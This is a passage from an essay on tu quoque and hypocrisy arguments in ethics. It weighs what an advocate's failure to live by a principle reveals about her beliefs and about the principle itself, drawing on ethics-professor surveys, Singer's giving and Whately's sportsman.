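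Even the chilli test would not convince externalists, who reject internalism and think that a person can make a moral judgement yet feel no motivation to act on it. They point to severe depression, in which someone may be sure that she ought to ring her mother but have no inclination to do so.

### Weakness of will

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates rejects the common opinion that many people "recognize the best but are unwilling to act on it" because pleasure or pain overcomes them (quoted in *A Critique of Davidson on Weakness of the Will*). He thinks that a pleasure close at hand looks bigger than it is, as nearby objects do, and that the person who gives in to it has misjudged its size.

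Philosophers still disagree about this. The encyclopedia entry *Weakness of the Will* describes a student who freely goes to a party while believing it would be best to stay in and study. It lists Hare, Socrates and Gary Watson among those who think such a case is impossible in the strict sense, and Donald Davidson, Alfred Mele, David Pears and Amelie Rorty among those who try to explain how it is possible.

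Ben would gain little if the sceptics were right to deny that someone can freely act against what she judges best at the moment of acting. On Socrates' account, the student misjudges what is best at nine in the evening and may judge correctly again by breakfast. Anna could likewise hold her view about factory farms for years and stop believing it for half an hour on Friday.

The sceptics are also talking about judgements of what is best overall, whereas Anna's claim is about what is morally wrong. Hou and colleagues suggest that some people think an act would be morally best but have prudential reasons, such as their own interests, for not doing it. Such a person need not be weak-willed. She might calmly decide to do something slightly wrong on this occasion. That attitude is unattractive, but she sincerely believes that what she is doing is wrong.

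### Neither believing nor disbelieving

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that questions like whether Anna believes the claim often have no yes-or-no answer. In his view, to believe something is to have a set of dispositions: to say it, act on it, draw conclusions from it, and feel surprise when it turns out false. Most of these usually go together. When someone has about half of them, he thinks it is wrong to insist either that she believes it or that she doesn't.

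Schwitzgebel's best-known example is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. But her spontaneous reactions don't match. She is more surprised when a black student makes a clever remark in class than when a white student does, and she needs more evidence to be persuaded that a black student is bright. He thinks that once we have fully described how she talks, feels and reacts, there is nothing more to discover about whether she "really" believes the races are equally intelligent.

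Caplan's later suggestion that vegetarians have doubts "on some level" fits this picture better than his original premise did. If Anna defends her view with conviction and feels bad about the chicken but never thinks of it while shopping, she is probably somewhere between believing the view and not believing it. It would then be no more accurate to say that she does not really believe it than to say that she does. She is also not being insincere, because she is not hiding an opinion that she knows she has.

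This account could excuse speakers too easily, since anyone whose conduct is embarrassing could claim to be in between believing and not believing. But it still allows that some speakers simply don't believe what they say. A man who preaches against meat on television and laughs about it while eating a steak has hardly any of a believer's dispositions, apart from speaking against meat in public.

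### Socrates tells Polus what he believes

Plato's *Gorgias* contains a famous precedent for telling an opponent that he believes something other than what he says. Polus, a young teacher of rhetoric, admires Archelaus, who murdered his way to the throne of Macedon. When Socrates refuses to call such a man happy, Polus answers that Socrates really agrees with him and just won't admit it. A little later, Socrates says that he, Polus and everybody else believe that doing wrong is worse than suffering it. Polus replies that nobody believes this.

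Socrates then tries to prove it. Polus does not accept that doing wrong is worse than suffering it, but he admits that it is more shameful. He also agrees that if one thing is more shameful than another, it must be more painful or more harmful. Doing wrong is not more painful than suffering it, so it must be more harmful, and therefore worse. Polus gives in, but he soon complains that the conclusions seem absurd to him.

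Socrates argues from what Polus has just said, so this is an ad hominem argument in Locke's sense. He never mentions how Polus lives. The historian of philosophy Gregory Vlastos explained the remark about what Polus believes in the same way, saying that Polus holds other beliefs that entail the claim, whether or not he has noticed. In that sense we all believe many things that we would honestly deny. But Polus could avoid the conclusion by taking back one of his answers. The next speaker, Callicles, says that Polus should have done so, and that he called wrongdoing more shameful only because he was embarrassed to say what he thought.

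If Callicles is right, the argument showed nothing about Polus's beliefs, because Polus didn't believe one of its premises. This helps to explain why Socrates often insists that people answer with what they actually think, a rule Vlastos called the "say what you believe" requirement. The rule stops an opponent from treating the discussion as a game, and it means that a refutation applies to the opponent's own opinions. When Callicles gives an answer merely to avoid contradicting himself, Socrates objects that they cannot examine the matter properly if Callicles speaks against his own opinion. Callicles retorts that Socrates does it too, and Socrates replies that if so, he is also in the wrong.

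The rule applies to the person who answers and does not let the questioner decide which answers are sincere. At each step, Socrates takes Polus's word for what Polus thinks. Under Caplan's belief premise, by contrast, someone's conduct overrules what he says about his own beliefs. Whether conduct is a good enough guide to belief to justify this is partly an empirical question.

### What ethics professors say and what they eat

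The best evidence is about ethics professors, who spend their working lives on moral arguments. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011) reports the results of a questionnaire sent in early 2009 to 980 professors in five American states. Replies came from 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They rated a series of actions on a nine-point scale from "very morally bad" to "very morally good", and then answered questions about their own behavior. The researchers could check some of these answers using state voting records, the membership list of the American Philosophical Association, and e-mails they sent the professors that looked as though they came from students.

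One of the actions was "regularly eating the meat of mammals". Sixty per cent of the ethicists rated it as bad, compared with 45 per cent of the other philosophers and 19 per cent of the rest. But 37 per cent of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, not much different from 33 per cent of the other philosophers and 45 per cent of the rest.

Schwitzgebel and Rust also report whether the same people condemned meat and ate it, which these averages don't show. Of the ethicists who rated meat-eating as bad, 27 per cent had eaten meat at their last evening meal, compared with 52 per cent of those who rated it neutral or good. In a group of 100 ethicists, about 60 would rate it as bad, and about 16 of those 60 and 21 of the other 40 would have eaten meat at that meal. If Ben knows only that an ethicist ate meat at her last evening meal, he should put the chance that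 she rates meat-eating as bad at 16 in 37, or about 43 per cent, down from about 60 per cent before he knew what she ate.

Statisticians would express this as a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of an observation if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here it is 27 divided by 52, or about a half. The dinner would be no evidence either way if the ratio were one, and would show that the claim is false if the ratio were zero.

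One dinner does not establish a habit, so Aikin would want to know what the ethicists usually eat. Only 27 per cent said that they ate no mammal meat at all. Even if all of them rated eating it as bad, about 33 in every 100 ethicists would still call it bad and eat it at least sometimes, which is more than half of those who call it bad.

Caplan could answer that these people don't believe the answers they gave. The survey can't refute him directly, because it records what people profess, which he distrusts. But the questionnaire was confidential, and a meat-eater who wanted to look consistent would have done better to rate eating meat as morally neutral. A few respondents said they would have liked to go back and change their moral ratings after reading the questions about their own conduct, but the online form had no back button.

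A better objection is that "bad" can mean anything from slightly bad to very bad. The ethicists' average rating was 4.0, one point below neutral, and someone who thinks eating meat is slightly bad may see no duty to give it up. Twelve respondents chose the worst rating, and none of them had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal. At the 27 per cent rate, about three would have. Twelve people are too few to prove much, and some may have given up meat first and become stricter about it afterwards. Still, Caplan would predict this result for people with a firm conviction.

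Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Young Female Philosophers Must Feel Bad About All That Meat They Eat*, reports that 78 per cent of respondents who never ate mammal meat called eating it bad, compared with 32 per cent of those who sometimes did. Among the meat-eaters, however, he found little or no relation between how bad they thought it was and how much they ate. This is awkward for internalists, who would expect people who feel slightly guilty about eating meat to eat slightly less of it. It also means that Ben can't tell what a meat-eater thinks about eating meat from how much of it she eats.

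All the figures for meat depend on what people said they ate, and some of them were not entirely truthful. About one in five of those who claimed to eat meat once a week had eaten it at their last evening meal, though at most one in seven should have. The researchers could also check who belonged to the philosophical association, and 44 per cent of the ethicists who were not on its list said they were members. The true gap between opinion and diet is therefore probably wider than reported.

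### The replications

Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and published the results in 2019. Like Schwitzgebel and Rust, they found that ethicists behaved no better than other professors on most questions. Meat was an exception. According to Hou and colleagues, the German-speaking ethicists judged eating it more strictly and reported eating less of it. Thirty per cent said they were strict vegetarians, close to the 27 per cent of American ethicists.

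Hou and colleagues ran another version in mainland China. Of the 4,482 professors they reached, 368 (about 8 per cent) completed the questionnaire, so the sample may be unusual. Only five rated eating mammal meat as bad, and about three-quarters called it morally neutral, so very few could have been breaking a principle when they ate it. Among the ethicists, ratings still correlated modestly (0.28) with how often they reported eating meat. The researchers found no significant link between attitude and conduct for voting, keeping in touch with one's mother, or giving blood.

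The Chinese questionnaire also asked whether believing that an action is wrong is sufficient motivation to act accordingly, a claim close to internalism. The average answer was 5.95 on a scale where 5 was neutral and 9 was strong agreement. The professors thus mildly endorsed a connection between belief and action, although their own answers mostly did not show one.

### Does it help if the person is scrupulous?

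Caplan's premise is about morally scrupulous advocates, and nobody chose these professors for their virtue. He is right that scrupulousness matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who reject a demanding principle break it 95 times in 100, and that ordinary people who accept it break it 60 times in 100. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.63. If Ben began by thinking there was a 50 per cent chance that Anna believed the principle, seeing her break it would lower that to 39 per cent. But suppose Anna is so scrupulous that she would break the principle only 10 times in 100 if she believed it. The ratio is then about 0.1, and the same breach would lower Ben's estimate to just under 10 per cent.

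The second calculation assumes that her scruples extend to this principle, which the American results give reason to doubt. Ethicists' opinions about voting correlated at 0.36 with how often they voted, according to state records. Their opinions about answering students' e-mails barely predicted whether they answered them. Those who thought it bad to ignore students answered 65 per cent of the test messages, and the rest answered 61 per cent. The published version, *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust 2014), reports that, compared with the other two groups, ethicists' attitudes and behaviour were most closely related for voting and least closely for charitable giving, which is what Caplan's argument about Dickens depends on.

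Those results describe groups, not how one person treats different duties. But someone could easily be strict about some duties and lax about others. If Dickens forgets to tip a waiter, he can settle the matter by paying a few dollars. A utilitarian duty to the poor never ends, because he could always give another dollar, and meeting it would take most of his income for the rest of his life. Presumably his parents also taught him to keep promises before he could read, and he met utilitarianism much later, as an argument.

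Hou and colleagues mention another explanation, from Schwitzgebel's later work, that most people aim to be about as good as their peers. A man who aimed somewhat higher would keep his word, go out of his way for his friends, and give generously to charity, but he would still go skiing.

Caplan can reply that a person with Dickens's sense of duty has shown, in many parts of life, that he generally acts on his judgements. That record is some evidence that he does not believe in a duty he neglects, particularly if the duty is as small and definite as the ones he performs. If Dickens said that he owed a particular charity five dollars and never paid, disbelief would be a good explanation. It is a much worse explanation of why he has not given away most of his income. Utilitarianism would require him to give up far more than a games convention, and to know that he would make such large sacrifices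 for a principle he believed, Caplan would need to have seen him make sacrifices of that size for other principles.

Ben could learn more about Anna by asking what she would do if obeying the principle did not take daily willpower. She might eat the chicken on Friday and vote the next day to ban factory farms, knowing that her lunches would cost more. Smokers who support a ban on smoking are in a similar position. If she voted against the ban in a secret ballot, and had no other objection to it, Ben would have a far better reason to doubt her than anything she eats.

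## What an advocate's failure says about the principle

Suppose Ben gets better evidence. Anna votes against the ban on factory farms and tells a friend, who tells Ben, that she has never worried about chickens. He is now sure she doesn't believe what she said at lunch, but he still doesn't know whether buying the meat is wrong, which is what they were arguing about.

In *The Argument from Conscience*, Caplan links the advocate's failure to the truth of the principle with a question: if even scrupulous utilitarians don't take utilitarianism seriously, "why should anyone else?" One possible reason they shouldn't is that advocates have thought about their view more than other people have, so their disbelief is evidence against it. Another is that a view nobody can live by asks too much of people and is false for that reason. This second objection could apply even if the advocate is sincere.

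### The lawyer who thinks her client is guilty

Leibowitz argues that an advocate's disbelief in her own conclusion is evidence against it. In his example, a defence lawyer has almost persuaded a juror that the defendant is innocent when the juror discovers that the lawyer thinks he is guilty. Leibowitz thinks the juror should become less confident of the defendant's innocence, even though none of the lawyer's arguments relied on her word and her opinion doesn't affect whether their premises are true. The lawyer may know things that nobody mentioned in court, such as a motive or a confession. She has also heard many courtroom arguments, and is probably better than a juror at telling a sound one from a rhetorical trick.

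He then applies this to Peter Singer's argument about famine relief, which he sets out roughly as follows:

1. You can give ten per cent of your income to famine relief.
2. Giving it will spare some people from suffering or dying for want of food, shelter or medical care.
3. Suffering and death of this kind are very bad.
4. You can give the ten per cent without sacrificing anything morally significant.
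5. If you can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, you ought to do it.
6. So you ought to give ten per cent of your income to famine relief.

The general principle in line 5 comes from Singer's 1972 article. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thinks more students of moral philosophy have probably read it than any other text. Singer supports the principle with the case of a child drowning in a shallow pond. Most people agree that a passer-by must wade in even if it ruins his shoes, and the principle explains why he must.

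If students learned that Singer did not believe his own conclusion, they could reason as the juror does. He was presumably making the best case he could, so he may have left out considerations on the other side. He is also an experienced philosopher, and students know that philosophers can argue convincingly for plainly false claims, such as that Achilles will lose to the tortoise. Perhaps Singer has noticed a problem that they have missed. Aikin makes a similar point about insincere speakers in general, calling a speaker's inconsistency "meta evidence" about her argument because it suggests she may have cherry-picked her facts or skipped the standard objections.

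Leibowitz sees limits to the comparison. New information can always weaken the case for a defendant's innocence, but Singer's argument is deductively valid, so if its premises are true, its conclusion is too, whatever else Singer may know. It doesn't take an expert to see this. But validity guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the premises, and Leibowitz says in a footnote that Singer could still have held back something that bears on the premises. This makes the limit less important, because people who reject the argument rarely dispute its logic. They doubt that giving sacrifices nothing significant, or they doubt the general principle, and an author who secretly shared those doubts might have had good reasons for them.

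The other limit is more awkward for Caplan. A defence lawyer has private information because she has talked to her client. Singer has no private information about the ethics of famine relief, so if philosophers' opinions are evidence, the majority view among those who work on the subject should count for more than his. Leibowitz imagines telling one class that Singer gives nothing but most moral philosophers give, and another that Singer gives but most moral philosophers don't. The fact that most of them give should be better evidence for the argument than the fact that Singer does. Leibowitz suspects that students would be more impressed to hear that Singer gives, though he admits this is a guess.

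The majority view may help Anna. In Schwitzgebel and Rust's survey, ethicists were far more likely than professors outside philosophy to rate regularly eating mammals as bad. If one advocate's private doubts count against her view, this difference should count in its favour, and probably deserves more weight than the doubts do.

Utilitarianism does worse by the same standard. In Singer's *Twenty Questions*, an interview for a philosophy journal, the interviewers observe that only a tiny minority endorse utilitarianism and that even they arguably fail to live up to it. BioEdge's *Peter Singer interviewed about, well, everything* reports his answer that his confidence drops "to some extent" when intelligent people reject the theory, but that he remains reasonably confident it is the most defensible view of ethics. He therefore accepts that other people's beliefs are evidence, but disagrees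 with his critics about how strong it is.

### How far the estimate moves

Nobody knows how reliably people's moral beliefs track the truth, but invented numbers can show what the answer depends on. Suppose there are 1,000 moral principles, half of them true, with one advocate each, and that advocates believe their principle 80 per cent of the time if it is true and 60 per cent of the time if it is false. Suppose also that a principle's truth affects an advocate's conduct only by affecting whether she believes it, and that advocates who don't believe their principle break it 95 per cent of the time.

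If the advocates are ordinary people, they might break a principle they do believe 60 per cent of the time. Of the 500 who defend true views, 400 are believers and 100 are not, and 240 of the believers and 95 of the disbelievers break the principle, which makes 335. Of the 500 who defend false views, 300 are believers and 200 are not, and 180 and 190 of them break it, which makes 370. If Ben learns only that an advocate has broken her principle, the chance that the principle is true falls from 50 per cent to 335 in 705, or about 47.5 per cent.

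Now suppose the advocates are so scrupulous that they break a principle they believe only 10 per cent of the time. The same method gives these results:

| What Ben learns about the advocate | Chance that her view is true |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| She is ordinary and breaks the principle | 47.5% |
| She is scrupulous and breaks the principle | 38% |
| She certainly does not believe it | 33% |
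| She is scrupulous and keeps the principle | 57% |

So Caplan is right that a breach by a scrupulous person is stronger evidence. But on these numbers no single breach can lower the estimate below 33 per cent, because at most it shows that the advocate doesn't believe the view.

According to the truth premise, a view is probably false if its dedicated advocates don't believe it. Whether that holds depends on how likely the view seemed beforehand. In this example, disbelief is twice as common among advocates of false views as among advocates of true ones. If Ben had thought Anna's claim 80 per cent likely, then learning for certain that she doesn't believe it would lower his estimate to 67 per cent, and he should still think it probably true. His estimate would fall below half only if disbelief were more than four times as common among advocates of false views.

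The last row of the table matters too, because anyone who counts an advocate's failures against a view must count her successes in its favour. Caplan says Huemer practises what he preaches about farm animals. By Caplan's own reasoning, this makes Huemer's view slightly more likely to be true.

All of this assumes that advocates are more likely to believe a view if it is true. If they believed true and false views equally often, say 60 per cent of the time, every figure in the table would be 50 per cent. Caplan's argument therefore works only if advocates' private judgement is fairly good. We have reason to expect that of a lawyer who has read the file and talked to her client, but it is harder to say why we should expect it of moral philosophers, who never find out whether they were right.

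### Advocates with the same upbringing

Caplan points to many advocates, saying that no utilitarian gives away everything he should and that even strict vegans live in houses. If Ben knew of five advocates who had reached their disbelief independently, the estimate would fall from 50 per cent to about 3 per cent.

But these advocates mostly grew up in societies where everyone drives and keeps most of what they earn. Suppose this upbringing determines what all of them privately think. Then watching a hundred of them break the principle would only make Ben surer that they share the same disbelief. His estimate would never go below 33 per cent, the figure for a single advocate whose mind he could read. Real advocates are presumably between this case and full independence, since they share a culture but also think for themselves.

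Ben would learn more from advocates who grew up with other habits. Jain monks, for example, sweep the ground in front of them to avoid stepping on insects. Their conduct makes it harder to argue that nobody who claims to care about insects really does. It doesn't show that insects matter, because the monks also had an unusual upbringing or training.

### Reading the argument for oneself

Someone who follows Huemer's advice to look at the arguments has less to learn from what the advocate believes. If Ben has read a thermometer, asking Anna for the reading will help him only if he might have misread it. Similarly, if he has worked through Singer's six-line argument, looked into what charities achieve and thought about the pond, he has already considered most of what could have led Singer to believe or doubt the conclusion.

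The gap between 80 and 60 per cent shrinks among views whose arguments Ben has examined and found equally convincing. Advocates might believe the true ones 72 per cent of the time and the false ones 70 per cent. If Ben were then certain that an advocate disbelieved the view, a 50 per cent estimate of its truth would fall only to about 48.

The gap need not disappear entirely. Leibowitz says that if a logician showed him a long, seemingly correct proof and he then learned that she didn't believe the conclusion, he would suspect a mistake. Ben may also be a poor judge of an argument that would cost him a tenth of his salary. Caplan claimed only that conduct can occasionally break an impasse. A drop of two points could settle the matter for someone who was exactly undecided, but it would not move Huemer or Caplan, who have examined the arguments for years and are confident of opposite answers.

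### When a principle asks too much

Anna's failure might also count against her principle in a way that has nothing to do with what she believes. Aikin calls this an argument from impracticability. Someone who thinks a plan is best has a strong motive to follow it. If she also has the means, and the plan fits her circumstances, her regular failure to follow it suggests it isn't practicable, and nobody ought to follow an impracticable plan. Aikin takes the idea from the conservative critic Peter Schweizer, who asked how liberals' prescriptions could work for other people if they didn't work for the liberals.

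The last step relies on the principle that *ought implies can*: people can have a duty to do something only if they are able to do it. The step from the advocate's failure to impracticability is weaker, because people can also fail through weakness of will. A father who smokes has every reason to stop and the means to do so, but his smoking doesn't show that stopping is impracticable, since many smokers have stopped.

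"Impracticable" also has several meanings. Keeping a principle may be impossible, possible with great sacrifice, or possible with little sacrifice but so unusual that hardly anyone thinks of doing it, though an onlooker sees the same failure in each case.

People have no duty to keep a principle if keeping it is impossible. But one ordinary person who keeps it is enough to show that people in general can. More than a quarter of the American ethicists said they ate no mammal meat, so the claim that people can't give it up is implausible.

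A duty can hold even when nearly everyone ignores it. Carbonell (2012), in *The Ratcheting-Up Effect*, gives the example of a cashier who hands a customer ten dollars too much. If keeping the money is wrong, it is wrong even if 87 per cent of people would keep it. Carbonell also describes a *New Yorker* cartoon that mocks how easily people mistake inconvenience for sacrifice, in which one "saint" puts up with a slow modem and another buys her shampoo in an ordinary drugstore.

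The essay *Care and demandingness* defines the demandingness objection as the claim that if a proposition implies that people should do something intuitively demanding, this is evidence against the proposition. The essay points out that similar objections make little sense for questions about facts or one's own interests. If someone will lose his legs unless he pays for an expensive treatment, the expense is no evidence that losing his legs wouldn't be so bad. A reader's reply to the essay says it is not obviously a mistake to treat the expense as evidence about whether he ought to pay. The reply also suggests that demandingness objections partly express the thought that most people won't do what the principle requires, which by itself is only a prediction about people.

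Leibowitz distinguishes a principle that is "very demanding" from one that is "too demanding". A very demanding principle requires more of people than they thought they owed. It is too demanding only if it conflicts with judgements about the limits of duty that they have good reason to keep. He thinks the line between the two depends partly on what people can do. If everyone's income were ten times higher and the cost of living hadn't changed, it would be much harder to argue that giving ten per cent was too much.

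On this account, what people do is evidence of whether a duty is too demanding. The claim that giving ten per cent to famine relief is too demanding would be weaker if almost everyone gave that much, and stronger if almost nobody did, including those who call it a duty. Leibowitz points out that this gives the advocate no special status. A generous dentist who had never heard of Singer would be just as good an example as Singer.

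### What moral saints can show

While Caplan looks for scrupulous people who fall short of a principle, Carbonell looks at people who do far more than anyone expects of them, whom she calls moral saints. One is Paul Farmer, a doctor who founded clinics for some of the world's poorest patients. In the early years he lived partly in a hut beside his clinic in Haiti and partly in the basement of his Boston office, and he had his whole salary paid to his organisation. Another is Susan Tom, a single mother in California who adopted more than a dozen children, all of them ill or disabled, and has no savings. Carbonell describes both as psychologically ordinary and good-humoured, and says they keep thinking they should be doing more.

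Tom shows that a person can bear such a life without becoming depressed or emotionally deadened, which someone could reasonably have thought impossible before hearing of him. Carbonell argues that others can then extrapolate downwards from his case, since a much smaller commitment would require a much smaller sacrifice. Someone who gives $100 a year already has a good idea of what giving $500 would be like, so she learns more from Farmer than from a slightly more generous neighbour.

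Carbonell concludes from this that saints increase what others are obliged to do. She holds that people can have a duty only if they could reasonably believe that it doesn't involve an unreasonable sacrifice, and that saints change what others can reasonably believe. Leibowitz agrees that saints are evidence that some sacrifices are less demanding than they seem, but thinks it highly contentious that duties depend on reasonable belief. On his view, Farmer's example could help people discover a duty they had all along.

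The example of moral saints can't prove that a principle isn't too demanding. Carbonell insists that saints suffer real losses even if they find their lives rewarding, just as a gymnastics prodigy's medals don't replace a normal childhood. Farmer went for long periods without seeing his wife and daughter. His example proves that someone can live this way, but not that morality could require it of everybody, and Carbonell thinks that lives like his may go beyond duty. Still, his example makes it harder to believe that giving a tenth of a comfortable salary is too much to ask.

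### How much Singer gives

Singer's giving has risen since the 1970s. He told Princeton Alumni Weekly in 2020 that he and his wife began with 10 per cent in that decade, when he was a graduate student. By 2000, according to Patel's *My family and other animals* (2000), he was giving a fifth, and the income from his two most successful books went to Oxfam and the animal movement. Carnegie Council's *Ethics Matter* (2011) puts the figure at 25 to 30 per cent. In 2020 Singer said they had given a third for the last 10 to 15 years and were working to get closer to half. The 2011 and 2020 figures don't quite agree, but both are higher than the 20 per cent that Caplan cited in 2014.

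Whether Singer breaks his own principle depends on which standard he is held to. In *Practical Ethics*, he says that people in rich countries with average or higher incomes ought to give at least a tenth, and he has long given more than that. In *The Life You Can Save*, he recommends only 5 per cent for people who are financially comfortable. The New York Review of Books explains that he chose this lower figure because he feared a stricter demand would put people off giving at all. But the principle he actually believes is much stricter. In *The Singer Solution to World Poverty*, he argued that a household needs about $30,000 a year and should give away the rest.

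In *The Pursuit of Happiness, Peter Singer interviewed by Ronald Bailey*, Bailey mentions an apartment in Manhattan and a house in Princeton. Singer admits that he is not living up to his own standards, though he says he is doing far more than most people. Bailey suggests that if Singer finds it impossible to follow his own rules, perhaps he should reconsider them.

Singer later gave a larger share of his income, so he could probably have given more at the time, and "impossible" was the wrong word for the strict principle. His record is better evidence that the principle is costly. It is also what one would expect from someone who believes he should give more and finds it hard, since someone who thought a fifth of his income was already generous would have had no reason to increase it to a third.

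Leibowitz's version of the argument asks people to give ten per cent, and Singer's own giving is some evidence that this isn't too demanding. Leibowitz asks, "If it is too demanding, why is it not too demanding for Singer?" He calls this evidence limited, since people sometimes do more than their duty. He also thinks that if Singer gave nothing, students could have blamelessly declined to study the argument, but that doesn't bear on whether the argument is sound.

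Singer hinted to Bailey that he would increase his giving once everybody else gave similar amounts. On his own principle this seems backwards, because there would be less need for his money if everyone gave. He told Akhtar, in *An Interview with Peter Singer*, that 1 per cent from everyone could solve the worst problems, but that people who try to act ethically must do much more because most people don't give it. He also rejects the philosopher Liam Murphy's proposal that each person need only do a fair share. Singer says that if a dozen children are drowning and eleven other bystanders do nothing, it isn't acceptable to rescue one child and go home. The remark to Bailey makes more sense as a comment on psychology. Giving away a third of one's income is probably easier when the neighbours do it too, which suggests that people hold back partly because such giving is unusual.

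The reviewer in The New York Review of Books wonders whether Singer really believes the strict principle, but suggests how he could fall short of it without being insincere. In his later work, Singer has tended to say that the principle states what morality requires, but that how much reason people have to do it depends on what they care about. Someone who held this view could keep part of his income and admit that this was morally wrong without thinking himself irrational. His conduct would then be poor evidence that he doubted the principle. The principle would also be less threatening than it first appears, because people could sometimes break it without acting against the balance of their reasons.

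### The care of Singer's mother

Around 2000, critics also accused Singer of hypocrisy over his mother, Cora, who had Alzheimer's disease. He was helping to pay considerable sums for her care. Patel reports the critics' claim that she could well have qualified for non-voluntary euthanasia by the standards in his own books. They could also object that the money would have done more good elsewhere.

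Singer replied that people were confusing two issues. He said he had never claimed that euthanasia was obligatory for patients who were not suffering, even if they were no longer persons in his sense, which involves self-awareness and looking forward to a future. His mother was not suffering, so if he described his view correctly, keeping her alive did not violate it. He conceded that the money could have done more for people who were starving or had an easily preventable disease. "I do not claim to be doing everything I should," he told Patel. He told Bailey that his sister also made decisions about their mother, and that if he had been the only one deciding, his mother might no longer have been alive.

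His concession makes him look more sincere. He holds that people are happier when they don't calculate the general good in their close relationships, so he could have offered a respectable utilitarian excuse, that the world goes better if children look after their parents even when the money could do more elsewhere. Instead he admitted that by his own standard there were better uses for the money.

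It is less clear what the case shows about the principle. Singer could have stopped paying for his mother's care, though presumably that would have been very hard emotionally, and very few people would have done it in his place. He had argued for impartiality for nearly thirty years and still paid, which is some evidence that stopping would be very hard for almost anyone. But many people will think that a son who cut off his mother's care to fund a clinic abroad would be acting wrongly. That is an objection to complete impartiality, and it would be just as strong if Cora Singer had stayed healthy or if her son had refused to pay.

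### When the failure helps the advocate

Aikin thinks that an advocate can sometimes turn the argument from impracticability against the critic, a move he calls "tu quoque judo". Al Gore campaigned against carbon emissions and flew to do it. Aikin says that Gore knew about the accusation of hypocrisy and had every means of avoiding it. If even he couldn't get by without flying, governments and industry had done little to provide alternatives, which was part of his complaint. Noam Chomsky gave a similar answer, "Should I live in a cabin in Montana?", when Schweizer reported that Chomsky held investments of a kind he condemned.

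Aikin compares Gore to a passenger on a train during a robbery. If all the passengers rushed the robber, they could overpower him, but a passenger who tried it alone would be shot. A passenger who says that everybody should rush the robber is not a hypocrite for staying in his seat.

Singer can't use this defence for the money he keeps, because a donor can pay for somebody's cataract operation without anyone else's help, whereas a passenger who attacks the robber alone achieves nothing. The defence isn't perfect for Gore either, since he could presumably have given some of his talks by video.

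The reply works only if the advocate fails because of the thing she is complaining about. The best example is the smoking father who tells his son that cigarettes are addictive, since his inability to stop is evidence that they are. Matthews likewise says in *Attacking authority* that an addict's loss of self-control can add to his authority when he warns others about the behaviour that led to it.

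Even then, the failure supports only part of what the advocate says. Gore's flights may show that people need better alternatives to flying, but they are no evidence that the climate is warming. If his flying counts as evidence that individuals can't manage without new technology and new laws, then giving up flying easily would have counted against that claim. Anna could make a similar point about Friday's limp salad if she were campaigning for better food in the canteen, but it would not help her show that eating the chicken was wrong.

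## When principle and conduct conflict, which should give way?

Ben can also tell Anna that what she says doesn't fit with what she does, and ask her to sort it out, without trying to guess what she really believes. She could stop eating chicken, stop saying that it is wrong to buy it, or explain why Friday's lunch was an exception. Ben doesn't need an opinion about which she should do.

### Whately's sportsman

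In *Elements of Logic*, Richard Whately's sportsman makes this kind of demand when he asks a critic of hunting why the critic eats animals. Whately goes through the usual excuses in a footnote. One is that people need meat, which he calls a "palpable falsehood" because much of the human race lives healthily without it. Another is that animals would overrun the earth if nobody ate them. Whately replies that this wouldn't justify eating fish, and that it would justify Jonathan Swift's satirical scheme for keeping down Ireland's population by eating babies. He thinks the true reason is that the critics enjoy meat and don't enjoy hunting, but don't like to say so.

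According to Whately, the sportsman has shown only that "this man is bound to admit" a conclusion, given his own principles or conduct. Whately thinks it fair to argue this way with people who won't listen to a general argument, as Jesus did when he defended healing on the Sabbath by pointing out that his critics would pull an animal out of a pit on that day. The sportsman's question has no force against a vegetarian. A critic who does eat meat can answer it by giving up meat, and that wouldn't make hunting any easier to defend.

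The philosopher Christoph Lumer (2011), in *Subjunctive Tu quoque Arguments*, similarly accepts using the tu quoque as an objection, to ask the speaker to remove an inconsistency, but not as an argument that she is wrong. A conflict between two claims doesn't show which to give up, and both may be false. When a claim conflicts with something the speaker has done, she can't take back the deed, so Lumer thinks she should withdraw the claim or at least explain the deed. Anna could explain hers by admitting that it was wrong.

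### Weighing one judgement against another

Conduct is neither true nor false, so it can't outweigh a principle by itself. The judgement that the conduct is all right does compete with the principle, but people who break their principles often don't make that judgement. If Anna thinks she was wrong to eat the chicken, her beliefs are consistent, and she needs to change what she eats rather than her principle.

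The sportsman's critic probably thinks that eating meat is fine. Suppose he is 90 per cent sure that hunting for fun is wrong and 60 per cent sure that eating meat for pleasure is fine, and has always treated these as separate questions. In 100 such cases, both judgements would be true in 54, only the one about hunting in 36, only the one about meat in 6, and neither in 4. If the sportsman convinces him that they can't both be true, the 54 cases drop out and 46 remain. His confidence that hunting is wrong falls to 36 in 46, or 78 per cent, but his confidence that eating meat is fine falls much further, to 6 in 46, or 13 per cent. If he had started out surer about meat than about hunting, his confidence about hunting would have fallen further. He can also keep both judgements by denying that the cases are parallel, as De Morgan did.

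Caplan tried to force this kind of choice on Huemer in 2021. He imagined someone who causes a den of mice to suffer horribly by building a swimming pool, and he expected vegans to see little wrong with it. Huemer answered that he would move the mice first. Caplan replied that a builder would have trouble finding the den, and that the mice would slowly starve while looking for another home.

Huemer replied that no such example could help. If vegans think what happens to the mice is less bad than factory farming, the comparison is irrelevant, and if they think it is just as bad, they will condemn the pool too. This overlooks vegans who think the pool would cause comparable suffering but still can't believe that building it is wrong. They would have to reconsider their principle. But Huemer evidently isn't in that position, and Caplan's own certainty about swimming pools can't put him in it.

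### What the speaker would say in someone else's place

Ben might say to Anna, "If you had three children and a cleaner's wages, you'd buy the cheapest chicken in the shop." In *Tu quoque arguments, subjunctive inconsistency, and questions of relevance* (2011), Anderson, Aikin and colleagues call this a subjunctive tu quoque, because it concerns what Anna would say or do if her position were different. They think the argument is relevant if the imagined position would improve her judgement, and irrelevant if that position would distort it.

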